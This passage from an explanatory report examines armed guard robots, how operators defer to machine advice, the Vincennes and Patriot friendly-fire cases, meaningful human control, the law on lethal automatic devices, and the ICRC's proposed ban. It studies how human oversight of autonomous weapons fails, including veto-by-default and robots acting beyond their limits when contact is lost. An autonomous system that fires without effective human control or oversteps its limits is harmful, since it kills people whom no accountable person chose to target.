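| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answer correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, the online group did worse than chance. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounds the results to a fall from about 70 percent correct to about 50 percent. That fall applies only to the cases where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, so the loss across all the decisions was probably about half as large. Agreement also made people about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although it was random and carried no information about the right answer.

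The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid influenced people no more than a projection of it did. Online, people still changed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box.

Participants began only about 55 percent confident, so it would have been reasonable for them to change their minds if the robot was usually right. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were, but they had no evidence for this.

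The experiments did not test trained soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats, and it tested memory for a symbol, whereas a guard has to interpret what a person is doing. Soldiers might do better, because an army can tell them how often the software is wrong and let them practise with it. A real robot's advice should also be much better than random, so deferring to it would do less harm. But participants had unlimited time to answer, while a guard robot's operator may have four seconds.

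Participants were less willing to abandon the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy". This is mildly reassuring for a guard post, because an operator who thinks he sees a farmer may be fairly hard to persuade otherwise.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. The first measure is not enough alone, because their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke. An operator at a guard post would usually be less independent than they were from the start, since he looks at the picture only because the software has raised an alarm.

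Military training and long acquaintance with an adviser may not remove the adviser's influence either. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes 62 American military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months, 41 with a talking robot and 21 with a human. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 30 cadets changed their answer, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

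The cadets knew the casualty figures for each option, so the study tested how people weigh lives, not whether they can recognise an attacker. It also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answer simply because someone asked them twice. But the cadets followed a human about as readily as a robot, which casts doubt on having a second soldier advise the operator as a remedy for overtrust.

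### The Vincennes: accurate data, mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but people decided what it was and whether to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those decisions from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

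The Vincennes was fighting small Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. A crewman picked up an identification signal that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still set to the area of the airfield. The ship never picked up the signal again, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the air-defence team had become convinced that it was an F-14. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

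In the last minute or so, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though the display at his station would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own display. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision. He fired when the aircraft was nine miles away.

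The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate. Medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects information that contradicts it. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, unidentified and silent. Both men defended Rogers's decision, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible.

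The American military was judging its own officers, and it did not have the airliner's flight recorder. Its verdict on Rogers therefore deserves more caution than its finding about the altitude, which came from the ship's tapes and was unfavorable to the crew.

Aegis would not have mistaken the airliner's climb for a descent, as the crew did, but it might not have done better without them. It could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and a program that fired at any aircraft that left a military airfield, kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have shot down the airliner.

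The crew's mistake could easily recur at a guard post. An operator who has just read "armed intruder" is likely to mistake a farmer's hoe for a rifle, and he may interpret everything the farmer does next in that light. Adding people to the chain helps only if they look for themselves. Rogers relied on an officer who relied on a petty officer, so his decision rested on one person's observation. Crowe also found that the large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recommended adding vital data to them. For a guard robot, vital data would include the person's distance, the recent video and the location of friendly patrols.

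### The Patriot: mistaken data, trusting crew

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Patriot crews trusted a system that had misidentified both aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reports that the system had classified one as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so an operator who looked only at the icon would have seen a missile.

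The Patriot batteries worked largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to question each target. But only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas the batteries were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, probably destroying every one, but they also engaged the two aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements were therefore mistakes, which matches the 18 percent reported by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

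The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that batteries had weak links to other radars. More control would have achieved little without fixing both problems, because an operator with no other source of information has no good reason to reject what the icon shows. At a guard post, a second camera or a radio link to the patrols could provide that other source.

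### What makes control meaningful

A human can therefore be in the loop and still control very little. The missing control is usually called "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that definitions of it tend to share. The operator needs training and clear information, as well as a way to intervene and enough time to do so. The system must be predictable and well tested, and someone must be accountable for it throughout its life.

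An operator needs the authority to refuse a shot in practice as well as on paper. If an army would court-martial him for letting one bomber through but would not investigate a mistaken shot, he has good reason to approve the shot even though he is formally free to refuse.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding account with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may fairly hold him responsible for its effects.

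A commander's reason for arming a guard robot is to stop attackers. A gun that fired on anyone who failed to answer a challenge would be responding to silence rather than to an attack, and would shoot a deaf man as readily as a bomber. Adding an operator who approves every alert would not make the system track the commander's reason any better. If the operator did not know how the software chose its targets, he would not satisfy the tracing condition either, though someone else in the chain might. On this account, having a human in the loop is not enough for control. It is also not always necessary, because people can exercise control through the system's design and the orders they give beforehand.

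The account is more useful for explaining why some arrangements fail than for showing that one works. Every real guard makes some mistakes in telling farmers from attackers, and the two conditions do not specify how many are too many. Someone still has to set a force threshold and measure the error rates.

### Control before the moment and during it

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish control in advance from control in real time. A commander who sets rules a week earlier has time to think but does not know who will come. An operator at the screen can see who has come but may have no time to think. They recommend making as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving the human able to make late changes.

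Researchers tried out their ideas in an early design exercise with eight soldiers and a simulated robot dog. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats, while unarmed robots helped to search for victims. Some soldiers said that human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The exercise was small and involved no weapons, and it recorded how much control soldiers felt they had, not whether they made better decisions. It suggests that soldiers would find constant requests for approval a burden, and they might then start to approve them without looking.

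Control in advance works best when the rule leaves the machine little to interpret. van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire automatically at fast incoming missiles, used in open water, where falling debris does less harm. They contrast a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision people have already made, with an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. A guard robot with orders to shoot "armed intruders" is much more like the boat, because the commander chose the words but the software determines whether they fit the man with the hoe.

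Hepworth and colleagues would go further and replace control with "meaningful human command". They model it on many Western armies, where officers state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leave the details to their subordinates. They argue that close control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy jams the connection.

In a fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when he learns of it.

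That is sensible for an ambulance, because everyone agrees on the goal and a poor choice would probably waste a few minutes. A guard robot that exceeded its limits when it lost contact might kill a farmer, and no later approval could undo that. The robot's purpose is also harder to carry out, since it can't "stop attackers" without knowing who they are. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles behind this style of command, does not apply to machines. Their proposal is more convincing for the robot's other tasks, such as deciding where to patrol or which camera to move.

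### Approval, veto or limits in advance

In the night approach, an operator can approve each shot, an operator can watch and veto shots, or a commander can set limits beforehand and let the robot act within them. If the operator says nothing, the robot holds its fire when it needs his approval, but the shot goes ahead when he has only a veto.

In the earlier example, out of every 1,000 people, the software flags 1.7 attackers and 3 harmless people who then ignore the warning, and it recommends shooting all of them. Suppose an operator judging independently would approve 90 percent of the shots at attackers and 30 percent of those at harmless people, and would answer in time in 80 percent of cases. An operator who defers to the software approves two-thirds of the shots he would otherwise reject, roughly as Holbrook's participants did. Suppose also that each attacker who gets through kills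 four people.

| Arrangement | Harmless people shot dead | Deaths at the post | Total | Total if killing a harmless person counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in advance, no operator | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Veto, operator judges for himself | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14 |
| Veto, operator defers | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 25 |
| Approval, operator judges for himself | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Approval, operator defers | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 20 |

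All the rates are invented, and the totals come from unrounded figures. A veto does best if every death counts equally. Approval does best if killing a harmless person is ten times as bad as failing to save someone, because a late answer then means no shot, and most of the people spared this way are farmers and defectors. Choosing between a veto and approval is therefore partly a choice about the force threshold, although it looks like a technical setting.

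In either role, an operator who defers to the robot loses most of the benefit of human oversight. If missed attackers and mistaken shots are weighted equally, requiring his approval is worse than having no operator, because his late answers let attackers through and he rarely prevents a mistaken shot.

The commander can also tighten the limits. If the robot may fire only at someone who has ignored a searchlight as well as the loudspeaker, the number of harmless people in danger falls from 3 to 0.6, assuming, as before, that two in ten of them keep walking. The searchlight warning adds about eight seconds and would improve all three arrangements. But limits cover only situations the commander has thought of, and an operator might recognise one he had not, such as the quarrelling couple in Kandahar.

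If a gun fires unless its operator vetoes the shot, a broken connection makes it fully automatic, unless its designers make it hold fire when the connection is lost. The veto is weakest against the runner, because the operator has only four seconds and can hardly use it in that time. He might still be blamed for the shot. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

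With the silent walker, the operator has time to do more than accept or reject a shot. He can ask headquarters whether a patrol is late, try another language over the loudspeaker, or tell the man to put down what he is carrying. Each can produce evidence that was not available when the software raised the alarm. These steps are probably the best reason to involve a human, and he has to be involved well before the robot requests permission to fire to take them.

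An army can test whether its operators catch the software's mistakes. During training shifts, with the gun disconnected, it can mix in recordings of harmless people whom the software wrongly flagged and count how many of those shots each operator refuses. It should also include recordings of real attackers, because otherwise an operator who refused every shot would get a perfect score. If operators approve nearly all the mistaken shots, the army should not count their approval as a safeguard.

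## The law on doubt, unattended deadly devices and responsibility

When a guard's shot kills someone, a court may have to decide whether the shot was lawful and who is legally responsible for it. The rules differ between war and peacetime. Courts have also dealt with simpler devices that fire with nobody operating them.

### Doubt about a person in wartime

The main wartime rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Both Koreas have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not. The protocol counts violence used in defence as an attack, so its rules on attacks also cover a guard who shoots from behind a fence.

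Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Soldiers may attack a civilian only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance, which is influential but not binding, sets three conditions for taking a direct part. The act must be likely to cause military harm, to kill or injure protected people, or to damage protected property. It must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

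A farmer who carries a bomb to the post meets all three conditions, but one who crosses the strip with a hoe meets none, even if the army has forbidden everyone to enter. Being in a forbidden zone is therefore evidence about who a person is, but it does not make him a lawful target.

Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat. It forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as surrendering or as helpless from wounds or sickness, provided that the person does not fight or try to escape. If any sentry at that distance would have seen the defector's raised hands, an army could hardly defend the shot by saying that its software could not detect them. The article leaves open whether a robot that sees better than a sentry must also recognise more.

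Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is not a civilian, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. A sentry can do this in the minute before he fires. A commander who switches a robot to automatic fire in the afternoon can't check a man who arrives at midnight, so he has to rely on the software to do it. What is feasible also depends on the danger, so Article 57 may require an army to wait longer before firing when its robot has no people behind it to protect than when it posts sentries.

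Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers Article 50. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the diplomats who drafted Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make it easier for soldiers to understand. In their view, the drafters wanted soldiers to act honestly on the information they had and to hold back when the signs were mixed, rather than start by assuming that everyone is a civilian. Under Norway's military manual, for example, the degree of doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking.

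This reading is easier to apply to a human than to a machine. A soldier may have no doubt that the man in front of him is an enemy, and then Article 50's rule on doubt does not apply. Software that works with probabilities assigns everybody some chance of being a civilian. If any such chance counted as doubt, the robot could never fire, so someone has to decide how large the chance must be, which amounts to setting a force threshold. The silent figure in the night approach, at 36 percent, would probably count as a doubtful case even under the British rule of "substantial" doubt.

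### The American manual since 2023

Until 31 July 2023, the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* said soldiers had no legal duty to presume that a person was a civilian. It argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and that enemies would exploit it by mixing with civilians. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The Department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the law still lets commanders make timely decisions based on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

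In Articles of War, Nasu and Watts object that the new wording goes further than the protocol, because it seems to apply to everyone from the start and not only in cases of doubt. They consider it unsettled whether such a duty exists in customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed. They also ask whether soldiers may aim a weapon or measure the range to a target before overcoming the presumption. The answer would matter for a guard robot because it might point its gun at everyone it tracks, including farmers.

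A lawyer who used to advise on targets makes a more practical complaint in a companion article, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*. Because some doubt almost always exists, military lawyers must now tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian, but they cannot say how certain commanders must be to set that presumption aside. Engineers programming the rule would have the same difficulty.

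The 2023 wording seems to be still in force. In late November 2026 none of the newest articles in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* collection announced a new edition, although that is weak evidence. But a good deal has changed around the manual:

- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismantled the Department's programme for reducing civilian harm, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.
- In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Giving no quarter means killing people who surrender, which is a war crime.
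- In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told them in a memo to "distinguish between those who fight and those who do not". Both statements appear in Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).
- Targeting doctrine approved in April foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

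None of this repeals the presumption, but soldiers learn rules mainly from training and orders, which can change while the manual stays the same.

### The same post under policing rules

Outside armed conflict, the United Nations' 1990 principles on firearms allow intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar standard in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a case that resembles the guard's problem. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button, so the soldiers took sudden movements as attempts to press it. The three were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car held no bomb.

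The Court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, but found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of arresting them at the border. They had also made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence and had presented it to the soldiers as fact.

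A court that followed *McCann* would mainly examine the planning behind a robot's shot, because the robot has no honest belief that could excuse it. The judges would ask who chose the threshold, how well the army had tested the software, and whether a second fence would have made the shot unnecessary.

Whether the rules of war or the rules of policing apply at a guard post depends on what is happening there at the time. The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice, not a peace treaty, but on most nights nobody is fighting. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about which rules apply when a South Korean guard sees one man at the wire, but they would agree that the rules of war apply if a battalion crossed the line behind that man.

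The two sets of rules overlapped at the Gaza fence. In 2018 the Israeli government told its Supreme Court that soldiers were handling the mass protests there under law-enforcement rules, although an armed conflict was going on. It argued that these rules allowed soldiers to shoot main instigators in the legs as a last resort, and the Court did not stop the practice. A United Nations commission of inquiry later found that live fire had killed 183 people at the protests that year, and that soldiers had shot many people who posed no imminent threat. The law-enforcement rules did not prevent this, partly because the soldiers judged what counted as a threat.

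A government may also claim to be at war because the wartime rules allow more force. Since September 2025 the United States has killed people on boats that it accuses of smuggling drugs, and it claims to be in an armed conflict with the cartels. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) judges these strikes by law-enforcement rules and disputes the Pentagon's claim to "a strong record of compliance with the law of war".

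For the night approach, the two sets of rules give these answers:

| Who is approaching | In wartime | Under policing rules |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy soldier who is not attacking | The guard may shoot him without warning | The guard may not shoot unless he threatens a life |
| A defector who is clearly surrendering | The guard may not shoot | The guard may not shoot |
| A farmer with a hoe | The guard may not shoot | The guard may not shoot |
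| A civilian bringing a bomb | The guard may shoot while the attack is under way | The guard may shoot if nothing less would save lives |
| An unidentified figure, 36 percent likely to be an attacker | The guard should treat him as a civilian and keep checking | The guard should warn, take shelter or use lesser force; killing him would be hard to justify |

Wartime and peacetime rules differ most in how they treat enemy soldiers. A robot programmed for war and left running after the fighting stops could go on killing people its owner may no longer legally shoot. Someone with the authority to decide which rules apply must therefore be able to change its settings quickly.

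### Spring guns

Long before robots existed, landowners protected their property with spring guns, firearms that an intruder sets off, usually by pulling a wire. In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after setting one off. The decision caused such protest that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns with intent to cause serious injury, except inside a house at night.

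The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an unoccupied farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning of the gun. A month later Marvin Katko came to steal old bottles and jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and blew away part of his leg.

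Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The court upheld the judgment on the principle that an owner may not do with a device what he could not lawfully do in person, and the Brineys could not lawfully have shot someone for stealing bottles. The jury's instructions made an exception for intruders who commit a violent felony or endanger someone's life.

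One judge dissented because he thought the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys meant to hurt anyone or only to scare intruders away. An army might similarly say that its guard robot is there to deter people. But the majority noted that Edward Briney never explained why he had loaded the gun if he did not intend to injure anyone.

The Supreme Court of California was stricter in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). After someone tried to force his garage doors, Don Ceballos mounted a pistol inside, and it shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face when nobody was at home. The boy had no gun or knife. Ceballos argued that he would have had the right to shoot if he had been there. The court upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon, reasoning that the burglary of an empty building threatened nobody's life and that an owner who was present might have realised that he did not need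 deadly force. It wrote that mechanical devices "are without mercy or discretion" and that they endanger children, firefighters and police officers. In a Virginia case that the Iowa court cites, a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

The California court also refused, in criminal cases, to excuse an owner whose device happens to hit someone he could lawfully have shot, because his guilt would then depend on who set it off. By the same reasoning, an army could not justify switching on a guard robot that confuses farmers with bombers by pointing out that the first man it killed was a bomber.

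Iowa has since made it a crime to set any spring gun that can seriously injure a person, under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017). Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, a law-journal column, asked what *Katko* means for security robots.

### The firing devices on the East German border

In the early 1970s East Germany began fixing automatic firing devices, called SM-70s, to the fence along its border with West Germany. When someone disturbed a wire, an explosive charge fired sharp steel fragments along the fence. The devices were on the eastern side, to stop East Germans from leaving. East Germany removed them by the end of 1984, under pressure from the West.

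After reunification, German courts convicted Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz, three former members of the East German leadership, over killings at the border. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), they argued before the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had been legal in East Germany. The Court unanimously rejected this argument because East Germany's own constitution protected human life, and leaders who had created a practice that flagrantly violated that constitution could not use the practice as a defence. The Court specifically criticised the mines and firing devices for their automatic and indiscriminate effect.

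On the same day, the Court upheld the conviction of a young border guard who had shot a man swimming away from East Berlin. Prosecutors could charge both the guard and the leaders for a killing like this. If a device killed someone, there was no shooter to charge, but the leaders could still be held responsible for the policy. Convicting them was easier because the policy was openly lethal, with orders to stop escapes at all costs. It would be harder to convict a minister who had bought a robot honestly believing that it could recognise farmers.

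### Landmines and the states leaving the ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which about 160 states have joined, bans such mines. It does not ban a charge that a soldier sets off by remote control while watching the target, so the same explosive can be legal or illegal depending on whether a soldier or a tripwire triggers it. The definition of an autonomous weapon system likewise depends on who triggers the gun. The convention does not cover a robot that fires a gun, because it defines a mine as a munition that itself explodes.

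Neither North Korea nor South Korea has joined the convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and they argue that mines would help them slow an invasion. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension.

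On such a border, a guard robot might do less harm than a minefield, because an army can switch it off and remove it when the war ends, while mines can keep killing people for decades. Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the campaign against mines, counted more than 5,700 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2023, most of them civilians.

Some of the rules for minefields would also suit guard robots. An older treaty on mines, which binds South Korea and the United States, requires armies to fence, mark and watch many minefields to keep civilians out. An army could do the same around the area its robot can hit, although a gun with a range of 800 metres would need much more fencing than a minefield.

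### How far the comparison with a robot goes

A gun that shoots everyone who crosses a line works like a tripwire with a longer reach, even if it uses a camera instead of a wire. A robot that examines people before firing is different because it can warn them and hold its fire when it sees a child.

The objection in *Ceballos* that a device cannot notice when force is unneeded is partly a claim about technology. It would be much weaker if tests at real posts showed that a robot recognised harmless people as reliably as a careful sentry does. The rule in *Katko* would apply however good the robot's camera was, so an owner who may not shoot a thief in person still may not use a robot to shoot him.

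In some respects a robot is more dangerous than a trap. A spring gun usually fires once, at someone who has touched it, while a robot can shoot many people at a distance. People also know that a tripwire has no judgement, so they keep their own families away from it. They may be less careful around a robot that is usually right.

The spring-gun cases are about private property in peacetime and do not bind an army at war. They are most relevant to guard robots at warehouses, pipelines and similar sites, where killing a burglar would usually be unlawful even if the robot had identified him correctly.

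### Who answers for one wrongful shooting

Suppose a guard robot set to fire automatically kills a farmer because its software misclassified his hoe as a rifle. Investigators find that the training images included few farm tools. The maker knew this and mentioned it in the manual, which the commander had not read. After a raid the week before, the commander had set the robot's software to treat attacks as more likely. An operator had four seconds to veto the shot.

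The programmers probably did not commit a war crime, since most war crimes require intent and they did not mean the robot to shoot farmers. A programmer who knew about the fault and hid it could be guilty of criminal negligence in some countries. But dozens of people may have worked on the software, and each may have done what the specification required.

The farmer's family could sue the maker over a defective product, though American law gives military suppliers strong protection. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier is generally not liable for a design flaw if the government approved a reasonably precise design, the product matched it, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. American law also bars such claims when they arise from combat, even if the victims were civilians shot by mistake. A federal appeals court dismissed *Koohi v. United States* (1992)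 for that reason, after relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in building the Vincennes's Aegis system.

The commander bears more responsibility. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to act. The doctrine fits a robot badly because a robot cannot commit a crime. But the commander is also liable for his own actions, and he switched on automatic fire without reading about a known fault. A national court might treat that as negligent homicide. If he left the gun on after the farmer's death, he could no longer claim he was unaware of the danger.

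The operator had little chance to prevent the shot in four seconds, so it would be unfair to blame him for much. It would be fairer to blame him if he had been given 25 seconds and had not looked at the screen.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, it answers for everything its armed forces do and must compensate for violations, so nobody has to prove which individual made the mistake. But someone still has to show a violation, and a reasonable mistake in wartime may not be one. The United States never admitted legal liability for Flight 655, but in 1996, eight years after the shooting, it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million to settle a case brought by Iran. No court-martial tried anyone for the shooting.

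### The responsibility gap

In this example there are several people to blame. Robert Sparrow, who later wrote about robots and surrender, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could kill people without anyone being fairly to blame. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then rules out the candidates:

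- The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the weapon's limits and its choice came from what it had learned since. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander is not to blame if his orders did not determine what the weapon did and he could not have predicted it.
- The weapon itself is not to blame, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

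Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have too much independence for their officers to control them fully but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that it would be wrong to use the weapons.

The most common reply is that a commander is to blame for using a weapon he cannot predict, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame even though he did not choose which child it bit. This reply is convincing when the commander knew, or could have found out, that the robot was unreliable, which is true of the commander in the example.

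It is less convincing when everyone has been careful. Suppose tests showed that the robot would shoot one harmless person in every 10,000 who approached, fewer than the sentries it replaced had shot, and the army had fenced the area and posted signs. The robot then shoots a farmer. Perhaps nobody is at fault, but that is also true when a careful sentry makes a reasonable mistake. With the robot, the family has no person who made the judgement and can explain it to them. In one respect, though, the robot's owners are more responsible than the sentry, because they knew the error rate and accepted it in advance. Sparrow's responsibility gap is widest when nobody has measured how the weapon behaves, and an army that deploys such a weapon is already at fault.

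Other replies accept that there is a gap and try to fill it. Marcus Schulzke (2013) would divide responsibility among everyone who shaped the robot's conduct, from developers to military and civilian leaders. That describes the example well, but if twenty people each carry a small share, a court may find no one responsible enough to punish. Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. The family would no longer need to find a culprit, and the state would have a reason to buy safer robots, although a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost.

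Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for a robot in advance, as a condition of holding the post. One objection is that this produces a scapegoat, since agreeing to take the blame for something does not give a person control over it. But the volunteer can refuse to sign, which gives him control over whether the army uses the robot at all. The proposal works best if he signs for particular things, such as the threshold, the measured error rates and the place where the robot will stand, because he then answers for a decision he made.

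### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested whether people judge a machine and a human differently for the same choice. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) described a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards a single miner. Some participants read that a repairman had to choose, and others that an advanced repair robot did. People blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. More participants expected the robot to sacrifice one miner for the four than expected the man to.

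If people judge guard robots the same way, they will forgive a robot less readily than a human sentry for holding its fire and letting an attacker through. That would push armies to set lower thresholds for firing. But the mine scenario, like any simple trolley case, did not include the uncertainty a guard faces.

A military version by Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) gave the decision to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Each could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. More than 80 percent of the people who were willing to judge the machines morally thought that the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding. The blame they assigned did depend on the decider. Participants saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which helped to justify what he did, and they applied that justification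 less to the machines. Only 51 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the drone, compared with 72 percent for the AI.

Neither experiment included an operator who shares control with a machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for crashes in which a human driver and an automated system shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. A jury that reasoned the same way might put most of the blame for the farmer's death on the operator, who had four seconds to prevent it, even though the commander and the maker had months.

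## The dispute over banning autonomous weapons that target people

A court can act only after a guard robot has shot someone. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want states to agree in advance that no weapon may select and attack people by itself.

### What the ban would cover

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to apply force against people. Others would stay legal, with limits on their targets, the scale of force, and where and for how long they operate, according to a report from the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement.

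In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for a treaty that would bar states from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of a mine in the Ottawa Convention. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target, represents people. Another clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. They could not attack a bus, for example, because one that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

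At a guard post, the two clauses would work roughly like this:

| What the robot does | Under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Detects, tracks and challenges people | Allowed |
| Recommends a shot, which an operator approves | Allowed |
| Fires at people unless an operator vetoes the shot | Forbidden |
| Fires at people with nobody watching | Forbidden |
| Fires by itself at a missile, an attack drone or a tank | Allowed, within limits |
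| Fires by itself at a pickup truck | Forbidden, even if the truck carries a bomb |

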